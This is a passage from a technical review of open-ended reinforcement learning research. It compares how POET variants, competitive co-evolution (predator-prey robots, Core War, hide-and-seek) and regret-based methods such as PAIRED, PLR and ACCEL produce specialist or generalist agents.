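In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at transfers in the video-game version. In their main game, an agent has to find a key and take it to a door while monsters chase it. The researchers grouped similar levels into "species" and traced how agents moved between them. Transfers from one species to another were rare but crucial to the system's success. They helped agents solve levels that direct training could not, much as the stumpy course did for the crouching walker. An agent can benefit from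 these transfers without remaining good at every level along the way.

### What ANNECS counts

Wang and colleagues measured a run's progress with ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers produced before it, including the archived ones, and if some walker eventually solves it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it rose a little more slowly after 30,000 iterations because harder courses took longer to learn, but it was still rising at 60,000.

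If Sᵢ is the set of counted courses that walker i can solve, ANNECS is the size of all these sets put together:

ANNECS = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ S₃ ∪ …|

The breadth of the best single walker is the most courses that any one walker solves. If 80 walkers each solve just one course, all different, ANNECS is 80 but the best walker's breadth is only one.

If one walker were a perfect generalist, scoring above the upper limit on every course the system could create, each new course would be too easy to qualify and the count would stop rising. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) predicts that POET will plateau once its agent can solve all possible terrains. A flat curve can therefore mean that the system can no longer create new kinds of courses or that it has produced an agent that can already solve any course, and a rising curve shows that neither has happened yet.

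In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes new tasks as code. The paper adds a third condition to the count by requiring a language model to rate each task as interesting compared with those already solved. This excludes trivial variations, but the count still doesn't require any agent to solve more than one task.

### Networks that can grow

All of POET's walkers had networks of the same size, with about 2,700 connections. Networks this small might be unable to learn several ways of walking, in which case their size would explain POET's specialists better than co-evolution would. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) tested ATEP, a version of Enhanced POET with networks that can grow. Each network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs, and mutations add units and connections. Each course has a population of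 networks instead of a single walker.

They compared two versions of ATEP with two versions of Enhanced POET, one with the usual two layers of 40 units and one with two layers of 20. The first version of ATEP kept Enhanced POET's transfer rule, so a newcomer had to beat the resident's scores and then replaced the entire population on the course. The second version based transfers on similarity. It measured the difference between two networks as

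δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where E and D count the connections and units that only one of the networks has, N is the size of the larger network's genetic description, W is the average difference between the weights they share, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the importance of each part. If the best networks on two courses differed by less than a threshold, a group of similar networks moved from one course to the other and replaced only the matching group there. The newcomers did not have to score higher than the residents.

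The similarity-based version did best. Its ANNECS count rose steadily, while Enhanced POET with layers of 40 units slowed after about 13,000 iterations. The version with layers of 20 units solved fewer than 80 courses.

Nasir and colleagues also repeated the test behind the 80-by-80 matrix, with 80 solved courses from each of the other three systems. Early agents did poorly, but late agents solved more of the courses, including some they had not trained on. The similarity-based version left the smallest share unsolved. Results are listed for each agent separately, in order of appearance, so a portfolio can't explain the improvement. This is the best evidence so far that POET's way of selecting agents can produce some breadth.

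In a different test, Nasir and colleagues took the 20 latest courses from each of the four systems and the latest agent that could solve each course. They tested each system's agents on the 60 courses from the other three systems, giving each agent 30 attempts at each course. The similarity-based version's agents left only 10% of the 60 courses unsolved.

That leaves 54 solved courses for 20 agents. Nasir and colleagues report the share of courses in each score range but do not explain how they combined the 20 agents' scores. If a course counted as solved when any agent solved it, 20 specialists could reach the same result by solving an average of fewer than three courses each. If the figure is an average over all 20 agents, most of them must be fairly general.

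The systems also did not face the same 60 courses. The best system was not tested on its own latest courses, which were probably among the hardest, but the other systems were. Its 60 also included 20 courses from the weakest system, and these may have been relatively easy. A course counted as solved at a score of 200 or more, whereas Wang and colleagues required 230.

A single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours, so Nasir and colleagues ran each system with only two random seeds and halved the number of active courses to 20. The similarity-based version also tested far more networks than the others and took about three times as long as Enhanced POET, so some of its advantage may be due to more search.

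The results also don't show that larger networks caused the better generalisation. The similarity-based version had the smallest networks for most of the run, while the other version of ATEP added units much faster and generalised less well. The poor results with layers of 20 suggest that a fixed network can be too small, but within ATEP the transfer rule seems to have mattered more than size. Nasir and colleagues attribute much of the breadth to transfers, which exposed agents to more courses. Under the similarity rule, a group of networks can enter a course without already being the best there, and the rest of the resident population survives alongside it. This could preserve skills that Enhanced POET would have discarded. One way to check would be to use the similarity rule with fixed networks of several sizes, since the last term of the formula works for them too.

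### Later versions on unfamiliar courses

Few of POET's other descendants report a cross-evaluation. In *LLM-POET* (2024), a language model designs the courses. The paper tests each co-evolved agent only on its own course, where it compares the agent with one trained on that course by PPO. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) cites work in which agents evolved together with environments made from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each update according to their neighbours. In difficult environments, this led to more robust and general solutions than evolving the agents directly.

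Zhou and Vanschoren (2022), in *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills*, applied Enhanced POET to a six-legged robot on three-dimensional terrain. They changed the method so that part of the terrain was new in every iteration, even when the robot stayed on the same course. This matters for breadth because no robot could rely on a fixed sequence of obstacles. They tested the robots on 32 terrains from a separate run, with five attempts on each. PPO and SAC in the table are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the last row combines SAC with Enhanced POET.

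| Training method | Easy terrains solved | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72% | 26% | 0% | 36% |
| SAC | 78% | 40% | 0% | 43% |
| Enhanced POET | 91% | 79% | 0% | 64% |
| Enhanced POET with SAC | 91% | 82% | 3% | 66% |

The robots trained by Enhanced POET coped with unfamiliar terrain up to a certain difficulty. But the test terrains came from the same kind of generator that Enhanced POET had used in training, while PPO and SAC had trained only on a simpler kind of terrain. Enhanced POET's advantage on medium terrains may therefore come from the variety of its training terrain, and domain randomization with the same generator might have done as well.

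Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) made a fairer comparison in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*. They let the two-legged walkers evolve their leg sizes as well as their networks, and used the same evolutionary algorithm in three settings. One group evolved only on flat ground and another in POET. The third group rotated through five courses, spending five generations on each: flat ground, pits, rough terrain, stumps and stairs. Whenever a walker scored 150 on one of the four obstacle courses, that course became harder. Each setting had ten runs with the same number of evaluations.

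Stensby and colleagues then tested all three groups on 50 unseen courses at five levels of difficulty. On flat ground, the POET walkers and the flat-ground walkers both beat the rotation group. On simple obstacles, all three groups did about equally well, and on the hardest courses the rotation group did best. POET's walkers scored highest on their own training courses and on slightly mutated versions of them, but after eight mutations the rotation group was ahead.

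The rotation group's scores were fairly low everywhere. Stensby and colleagues suggest that its walkers gave up speed for caution, because a walker that failed on any one of the five courses was likely to disappear from the population. They also note that their POET runs were too short to reach very difficult courses, so longer runs might have narrowed the gap.

In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues had already suggested combining this kind of pressure with POET's supply of new courses by using compound environments, in which a walker's score would be the total of its scores on several courses. A change that gained a walker one point on one course but lost it a hundred on the others would then no longer count as an improvement.

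## Other agents as the environment: predators, hide-and-seek and Core War

Unlike a POET course, which stays the same while a walker trains on it, an opponent can learn, so each time one side improves, the other faces a new problem that nobody had to design. Researchers call this competitive co-evolution, or self-play when an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. In most early experiments with competing robots, both sides kept changing until the end of the run without getting better overall, although one might expect competition to produce generalists, because an agent needs a broad repertoire to beat whatever its rivals come up with.

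### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Two co-evolving populations can keep adapting to each other without improving, as they would in rock, paper, scissors. If everyone in the second population plays rock, selection in the first favours paper. The second then switches to scissors, the first to rock, the second to paper, the first to scissors, and the second back to rock. Each switch turns losses into wins, but after six switches neither population is any better at the game. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe this cycling as the most common outcome of competitive co-evolution experiments and note that biologists have also found it in side-blotched lizards.

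Forgetting needs a slightly richer game. Suppose the players get a glimpse of the opponent's hand and can learn a separate reply to each throw, so that a perfect generalist is possible. If the opponents stop throwing rock for a thousand generations, a mutation that ruins the reply to rock does no harm, and the skill decays. When rock comes back, the population has to learn the reply again. (COvolve, a later system, mixes policies to prevent this.)

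Disengagement happens when one side wins everything. If only one population gets the glimpse and always uses it correctly, all its members score 100% and all their opponents score zero. Selection then no longer favors better players in either population. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that the populations drift at random, so even a nearly optimal one is likely to get worse. They propose restraining the winning side. POET's score limits for new courses serve a similar purpose.

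Scores against current opponents cannot reveal these failures. If predators catch half of the prey in every generation, both sides may be improving at the same rate, or neither may be improving. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, call progress local if it is against current opponents, historical if it is against past ones, and global if it is against all possible ones. Nobody can test an agent against all possible opponents, so they estimate global progress by testing agents against opponents from separate runs, and treat success against later generations of the same run as a further indication.

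### Predators and prey

The usual protection against forgetting is an archive. In the "hall of fame" that Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in 1997, the best agent of each generation joins a permanent collection, and new agents compete against its members. This rewards agents for beating past opponents, but they can overfit to the collection. In a 1998 experiment, robots that evolved against a hall of fame became better at beating its members but were less effective than robots that evolved without one.

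Simione and Nolfi tried a different approach with simulated predator and prey robots. Each robot was 17 cm wide, was controlled by a small neural network, and moved around a walled arena of three by three metres. A trial lasted up to 100 seconds. The predator's score was the fraction of the trial time left when it touched the prey, and the prey's score was one minus that. Simione and Nolfi gave the prey a slightly higher top speed than the predators so that neither side would win everything.

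Their "Generalist" algorithm keeps 80 predators and 80 prey. While one species evolves, the other stays fixed, and they swap every 500 generations. For the evolving species, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Sort the 80 opponents into ten groups of eight, according to which agents do well against them, and take the best opponent from each group.
2. For each of these ten opponents, choose the agent that does best against it.
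3. Evolve the chosen agents against the ten opponents for 100 generations. A mutated copy replaces its parent if it scores at least as well.
4. Test the ten evolved agents and the original 80 against all 80 opponents, and keep the best 80 agents. Scores against strong opponents count for more.

The last step filters out agents that only exploit the opponents they trained against. Suppose an agent's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 against its ten training opponents but falls from 0.5 to 0.4 against the other 70. Its average over all 80, ignoring the extra weight for strong opponents, drops to 0.45, so it ranks below the agent it came from. This step amounts to selecting by row average in a cross-evaluation matrix, whereas POET's transfers take the highest score in each column. The grouping in step 1 works much like Enhanced POET's measure of novelty.

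Simione and Nolfi ran the algorithm five times for 150,000 generations. By the end, predators scored about 0.25 against the prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Robots that evolved later also did better against opponents from later generations than their own. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000 or earlier. This progress was statistically detectable up to generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey.

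In a plain version, all 80 robots evolved against all 80 opponents, with none held back for the final test. This version produced no lasting progress of either kind, although its robots faced more opponents at a time. Another version kept the final test but dropped the grouping of opponents and the extra weight for strong ones. Its robots also improved for a long time, but the robots from the full algorithm did better against them than against each other. The held-back opponents therefore seem to matter most, and variety among the training opponents also helps. The results were similar when Simione and Nolfi placed an obstacle in the middle of the arena.

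Nolfi and Pagliuca later compared a version of the Generalist algorithm with three methods that use archives. The simplest drew opponents at random from a hall of fame. Maxsolve* limited the size of the archive and removed agents that other members outperformed. Archive* let ten populations contribute to a shared archive, which made its members more varied. Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times, for 75 billion simulation steps per run. They then tested the best predator from each of the 40 runs against the best prey from every run.

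| Method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Most of these opponents came from other runs, so the robots had never met them or their ancestors. All four methods made global progress in the long term, but only the Generalist algorithm improved in every phase of the run. This is a better result for archives than the 1998 experiment suggested. Two of the Generalist algorithm's ten predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. Another was generally effective but spun harmlessly on the spot when one prey moved back and forth in front of it.

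These robots are generalists with respect to opponents. They always had the same body, arena and task, so the tests don't show whether a good predator could do anything other than catch prey.

### Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied competition among programs written by a language model in Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for example by placing an illegal instruction where an opponent is about to read. Warriors can also copy themselves or rewrite their own code.

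Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against fixed opponents, running a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written warriors. In each search, the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors' code. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and a single one defeated or tied with only 27.9% on average.

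They then ran the competition in rounds. In round t, the search looks for the warrior w with the highest expected value of

fitness(w; w₀, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where w₀ is the starting warrior and the others are the winners of earlier rounds, which no longer change. All of them fight in the same memory. At each moment the surviving warriors share a fixed reward equally, so it pays both to survive and to eliminate others. Within a round, the search keeps the best warrior of each type, defined by how much memory it uses and how many parallel threads it starts. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best warrior, the search worked significantly less well.

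They ran this 96 times, each time from a different human-written warrior, and tested the winners on 317 human-written warriors not used in training. On average, winners from later rounds defeated or tied with more of these warriors. One warrior from these runs defeated 80% of the 317 and tied with another 4%. Evolving against a growing series of opponents thus produced single programs that could defeat or tie with most unfamiliar opponents. Some of the improvement may come from more search, since each round could build on the winners of all earlier rounds.

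Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past winners a new warrior had to face. Generality rose even when new warriors faced only the latest winner, but facing up to ten led to 77% fewer cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Facing only the latest winner may have done less harm than expected because every search started with all the earlier winners in its collection, so old tactics remained available even when they weren't being tested.

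The runs also converged weakly in behaviour, though not in source code. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the 317 test opponents, and these scores became more alike across runs. The effect appeared only in statistics over many runs, and at the rate they measured, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed less and less within each run, partly because each new opponent makes less difference as the list of opponents grows, but that does not explain why separate runs became more similar. Core War, unlike rock, paper, scissors, seems to have some tactics that work against most opponents. Warriors that started many threads tended to do best, probably because an opponent has to stop every thread to win.

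### Hide-and-seek

An agent that beats unfamiliar opponents has still only shown skill at one game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from a project led by OpenAI, also tested whether competition teaches skills that are useful for other tasks. Simulated agents trained by playing hide-and-seek in teams of one to three, in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Hiders received 1 point per time step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

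The agents received no reward for using objects, but they went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built forts out of boxes and locked the boxes in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the forts.
4. After 10 million more, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the fort. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding.
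6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building a fort.

The agents kept acquiring skills under a fixed scoring rule, because each new strategy became worthwhile only once the other team had changed. The number of stages also depended on how varied the arena was. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had only one member. Without walls, four appeared with teams of one to three, and two with teams of one. Baker and colleagues expected no further stages in this arena, so the process was not open-ended.

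The trained agents could cope with somewhat larger games. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of the usual maximum of three, or when there were extra ramps or boxes. Seekers also faced these unfamiliar conditions, though, so the hiders' reward alone doesn't show how well each side adapted.

For a stricter test, Baker and colleagues replaced the trained network's final layer and trained it further on five new tasks. In the object-counting task, they froze the rest of the network to see what information it already held. They compared the results with those of a network trained from scratch and one first trained to explore, with rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

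| Test | What the agent has to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both alternatives |
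| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most surprising, because building a shelter is so similar to building a fort. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were tied to the game, so it could reuse what it had learned about recognising objects but not about handling them. First-stage agents, which had never used a tool, also did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages.

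Agents also gained some skills and lost others as training progressed. Performance on lock-and-return rose steadily and was 20% better at the sixth stage than at the first. Agents from the first stage did extremely well at object counting, but later ones forgot how to do it even as their play became more sophisticated. Competition made the agents versatile within hide-and-seek but gave them only a small head start on other tasks, each of which required more training. XLand, by contrast, varied the goals as well as the co-players.

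### Roles in a team

Other agents can be partners as well as opponents, and partners often divide the work. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup in a small kitchen. They measured specialisation by comparing how often each agent performed actions such as fetching onions or serving. The measure is 0 if both agents have the same mix of actions and 1 if their actions don't overlap at all. They counted a team as specialised if it scored 0.5 or higher.

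Their prediction relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job gets when several processors share it. If subtask i takes up a fraction fᵢ of the work and a second agent speeds it up by a factor sᵢ, the speed-up for the whole job is

S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

If two agents can do a subtask side by side, s is 2. If a narrow passage or a single pot leaves room for only one, s is 1. When half the work allows two agents and the other half only one, S is 1/(0.25 + 0.5), or about 1.33. The closer S is to 2, the more a team gains from both agents making whole soups in parallel, and the closer it is to 1, the more sense it makes to take separate roles.

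In their second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues kept every kitchen at five by five squares and varied the dividers, the number of pots, the positions of the workstations and the recipe. Of the 140 teams they analysed, 81 specialised, and most teams were close to one extreme or the other. Specialisation averaged 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. The layout with a long divider averaged 0.75, and the other five between 0.30 and 0.40. Teams tended to specialise less when the predicted speed-up was higher (a correlation of −0.67), and a simple classifier that used the predicted speed-up was right on about 91% of test cases.

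Larger kitchens also seemed to encourage separate roles. In the first experiment, with 3,200 kitchens of various sizes, about three-quarters of the teams specialised. To isolate the effect of size, Mieczkowski and colleagues enlarged a kitchen in ways that left the best strategy unchanged. With a three-onion soup, average specialisation rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while the reward fell by half. They conclude that agents settle for separate roles when a better shared strategy is hard to find. They also report that size had this effect when the agents could not enter the added space, but by their own correlations, specialisation in those kitchens did not rise significantly with size for either recipe.

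An agent that specialises in one role may still be able to handle new tasks. If it only serves soup, it may know how to cook it but have a partner who is already at the pot. Two agents that swap jobs halfway through a game would count as generalists because they would have the same mix of actions. Each team also trained in a single kitchen, so even a team of "generalists" might fail in another one. Researchers would have to give an agent a new kitchen, or a partner that takes over its usual job, to find out what it can do.

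Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game shows that agents with the same abilities can take on different roles. In one variant, seekers tried to collect food and three hiders, all using the same neural network, tried to stop them. Two hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, while the third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to trap them there.

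## ACCEL: one agent trained on the levels where it falls short

A POET walker trains on one course at a time, so it can forget how to cross the others without doing worse on its own. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) also makes new levels by slightly changing old ones, but it trains only one agent, mostly on levels where that agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible return. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests ACCEL in mazes and in the walking simulator that POET uses.

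ACCEL belongs to a line of research called unsupervised environment design, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues defined in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). A designer leaves some parameters of an environment free, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm sets them to suit the agent's current policy. Domain randomization is the simplest solution because it ignores the policy.

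### Regret and impossible levels

The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U is the expected return and π* is the best policy for that particular level. A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

min over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

The table below gives the regret of the invented agents from the first section, assuming the best achievable return on each of their three levels is 1.0. It also includes a fourth level with a wall that no agent can climb.

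| | Wide gaps | Tall stumps | Steep slopes | Impossible wall | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Agent C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Agent D, the generalist that would lose every transfer contest in POET, comes out best.

An adversary is a program that picks levels to challenge the agent. If it picks the level with the lowest return, it will send Agent D to the wall every time, because the return there is zero, and Agent D will learn nothing. An adversary that picks the level with the highest regret will choose one of the other three. Dennis and colleagues saw this difference with a simulated hopping robot whose adversary pushed on its joints. They limited the pushes for the first 300 iterations. After that, the return-minimising adversary made the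 task impossible and the robot's reward stayed at zero, while the regret-maximising adversary kept the task feasible. POET also avoids impossible courses, but it relies on score limits that people set by hand.

### PAIRED and its guarantee

In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent, the antagonist, to stand in for the best policy, which is usually unknown. An adversary builds a level, and the antagonist and the protagonist, the agent they want to train, each play it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. If quick solutions earn more, the antagonist earns most on easy levels, so the adversary does best by building the easiest level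 that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder levels.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy under two conditions. The three networks must be in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing its policy alone. The adversary and antagonist must also be unable to do better by changing their policies together. They also proved that a minimax regret policy will solve every solvable level if a single policy can do so, every return is clearly a success or a failure, and returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.

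The mazes in Parker-Holder and colleagues' experiments don't meet the last requirement. An agent there earns 1 − T/250 for reaching the goal after T steps and nothing for failing, so a very slow success earns hardly more than a failure. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9 in an easy maze and 0.3 in a long one. An agent that finishes the easy maze slowly, for a return of 0.5, has a regret of 0.4 there, which is more than the 0.3 it would have for failing the long maze. Minimising the worst regret can therefore favour speed in easy mazes over finishing long ones.

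It is also doubtful that training reaches an equilibrium at all. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED is unlikely to, because both sides are neural networks and their game lacks the mathematical structure that would make training settle. In their own method, the adversary only chooses the probability yᵢ of training on each level i in a fixed collection, and it maximises

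Σ yᵢ × Regret(π, i) + αH(y)

H(y) is the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. The entropy term, weighted by α, stops the adversary from putting all the probability on one level. With this change, they proved the field's first convergence guarantee, though only for convergence to a policy that small adjustments can't improve. Their practical version relaxes several assumptions of the proof, for instance by replacing levels in the collection during training. It beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks.

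In PAIRED's first tests, its agents solved 40% of trials in a test maze called Labyrinth and 18% in another called Maze, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained by a return-minimising adversary. Agents trained by domain randomization solved neither. This advantage disappeared in later work. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents on random mazes with 0 to 60 blocks, and these agents solved an average of 62% of trials across twelve unfamiliar mazes, against 39% for PAIRED. One problem is that PAIRED's adversary is hard to train, because it has to place every block before it gets any feedback on the maze. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) also reports that in a car-racing game, the adversary often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

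### Returning to levels that still teach something

Prioritized level replay (PLR) gets its levels from a random generator instead of an adversary, then selects which ones the agent should revisit. The original version, from *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), selects levels based on an estimate of how much the agent could still learn from each one and how long ago the agent last trained on it.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues showed that picking levels in this way can take the place of an adversary. They extended PAIRED's equilibrium guarantee to PLR, on the condition that the agent trains only on replayed levels and plays new ones just to score them. If it trains on new levels as well, its worst regret at equilibrium can exceed the optimum by up to

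2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where p is the probability of replaying a level, and B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the agent replays levels half of the time, this comes to 1, so the guarantee is empty. In their experiments, agents that skipped training on the new levels also did better on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks, despite learning from less data.

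Without an antagonist, PLR needs another way to estimate regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used the agent's value function, which predicts at every step how much return is still to come. Their "positive value loss" is

(1/T) × Σ max(Aₜ, 0)

where T is the length of the episode and Aₜ measures how much better the episode went from step t onwards than the value function had predicted. On an impossible level the agent learns to expect nothing and gets nothing, so the score is about zero. It is also about zero on a level the agent has mastered, if the predictions there are accurate. An alternative called maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the predicted return. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues describe the first estimate as highly biased, because it depends on a policy that may be far from the best one.

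### How ACCEL evolves its levels

PLR has to wait for the random generator to produce a useful level. This takes longer as levels get larger and the agent gets better. ACCEL builds on the useful levels it has already found:

1. With a probability of 20% for mazes or 10% for obstacle courses, generate a very simple level, such as an empty room. Run the agent on it without training and estimate the regret by positive value loss. If the estimate is high enough, add the level to the collection.
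2. Otherwise, draw a level from the collection and train the agent on it.
3. Make a copy of that level with a few random edits. In a maze, ACCEL makes five, each of which might add a block, remove one or move the goal. On a course, it makes three small changes to parameters such as gap width.
4. Run the agent on the edited level without training, and estimate its regret on both versions.
5. Update the collection with whichever versions score high enough, and start again.

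The collection holds up to 4,000 mazes or 1,000 courses. Only the levels evolve through mutation and selection. The agent is one network from start to finish, and every training step changes the weights it uses on all levels. If a change helps on one course but hurts on others, regret rises on the others, which makes them more likely to be used in training again.

To choose a level in step 2, ACCEL uses PLR's rule, which methods as recent as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still use:

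P(level i) = (1 − ρ) × Pscore(i) + ρ × Pstale(i)

Pscore favours levels with high estimated regret, and Pstale favours levels that the agent hasn't visited for a long time. For obstacle courses, Parker-Holder and colleagues made Pscore proportional to 1/rank¹⁰, so under Pscore the top-ranked course is about a thousand times as likely as the second. The ranking changes as the agent learns. They also set ρ to 0.5, so half of all draws depend only on the time since the last visit, which gives old skills a protection that POET lacks.

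ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If so, editing one useful level should produce many more. Edits can also make memorised solutions useless. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of one maze that look much the same from the starting point. In one, the agent can go up or left, in another the goal is on the left, and in the third a wall blocks the left path. Always turning the same way would fail in at least one of them, so the agent has to explore.

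### Results in mazes

The agents trained on 15-by-15 grids and could see only a small part of the grid at a time. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested them on twelve other mazes, most of them designed by people. The figures are averages over five training runs per method.

| Training method | Trials solved |
|---|---|
| Return-minimising adversary | 5% |
| PAIRED | 39% |
| Domain randomization | 62% |
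| PLR | 71% |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 88% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 90% |

Domain randomization, which doesn't adapt levels to the agent, already produced agents with considerable breadth. Choosing levels according to the agent's performance added nine percentage points to the solved rate, and editing those levels added nearly twenty more. In a shorter experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edits with extra random mazes, and the solved rate fell from 79% to 58%.

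The agents then faced unseen mazes of 51 by 51 squares, which could take more than 5,000 steps to solve. ACCEL's agents solved 53% and PLR's solved 25%, while all other methods failed. At 101 by 101 squares, ACCEL's agents solved only 8%, compared with 4% for both PLR and domain randomization. The successful agents in the 51-by-51 mazes roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping to the wall on one side. This rule works in any maze whose walls are all connected, so a generalist here needs only one good strategy, though obstacle courses may not have such a strategy.

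ACCEL's agents also seem to have kept their earlier skills. Parker-Holder and colleagues traced 20 mazes from late in training back to their ancestors and tested agents from different stages on all of them. An agent from a quarter of the way through training could reliably solve only mazes with few blocks and short paths. The final agent could solve almost all the mazes, old and new. POET's late walkers, by contrast, had limited success on older courses, though it's not quite fair to compare mazes with walking.

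### Results on obstacle courses

For their closest comparison with POET, Parker-Holder and colleagues used only the obstacles from POET's 2019 version. They trained ten agents with each of three methods and tested them on courses with one kind of obstacle, on the simulator's standard hard course, and on courses that meet POET's definition of extremely challenging. Every trial had newly generated obstacles. ALP-GMM in the table is an earlier method that adjusts the distribution of training levels based on the agent's recent performance.

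| Test courses | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Standard hard course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extremely challenging | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL's lead is large except on gaps, where it is within the margin of error. None of the agents had seen stairs in training, so ACCEL's 12% on stairs shows a small amount of transfer to a new kind of obstacle. ACCEL also scored 12% on extremely challenging courses, so most attempts failed, although six times as many succeeded as with the next best method.

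In a related experiment with more kinds of obstacle, training on varied courses seemed to lower scores on the standard hard course very little. ACCEL's agents averaged 236 on it, while an agent with the same network and learning algorithm scored 239 after a billion steps of training on that course alone. ACCEL's agents trained for about twice as many steps, but spread over many kinds of course. Starting with easy courses mattered more here than in the mazes. Across six tests, agents averaged 203 when ACCEL started with easy courses and 141 when it started with random ones.

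These agents' networks had two layers of 64 units, compared with 40 per layer in POET's walkers, and about twice as many connections. They were still very small, so size alone probably doesn't explain why POET's walkers specialised.

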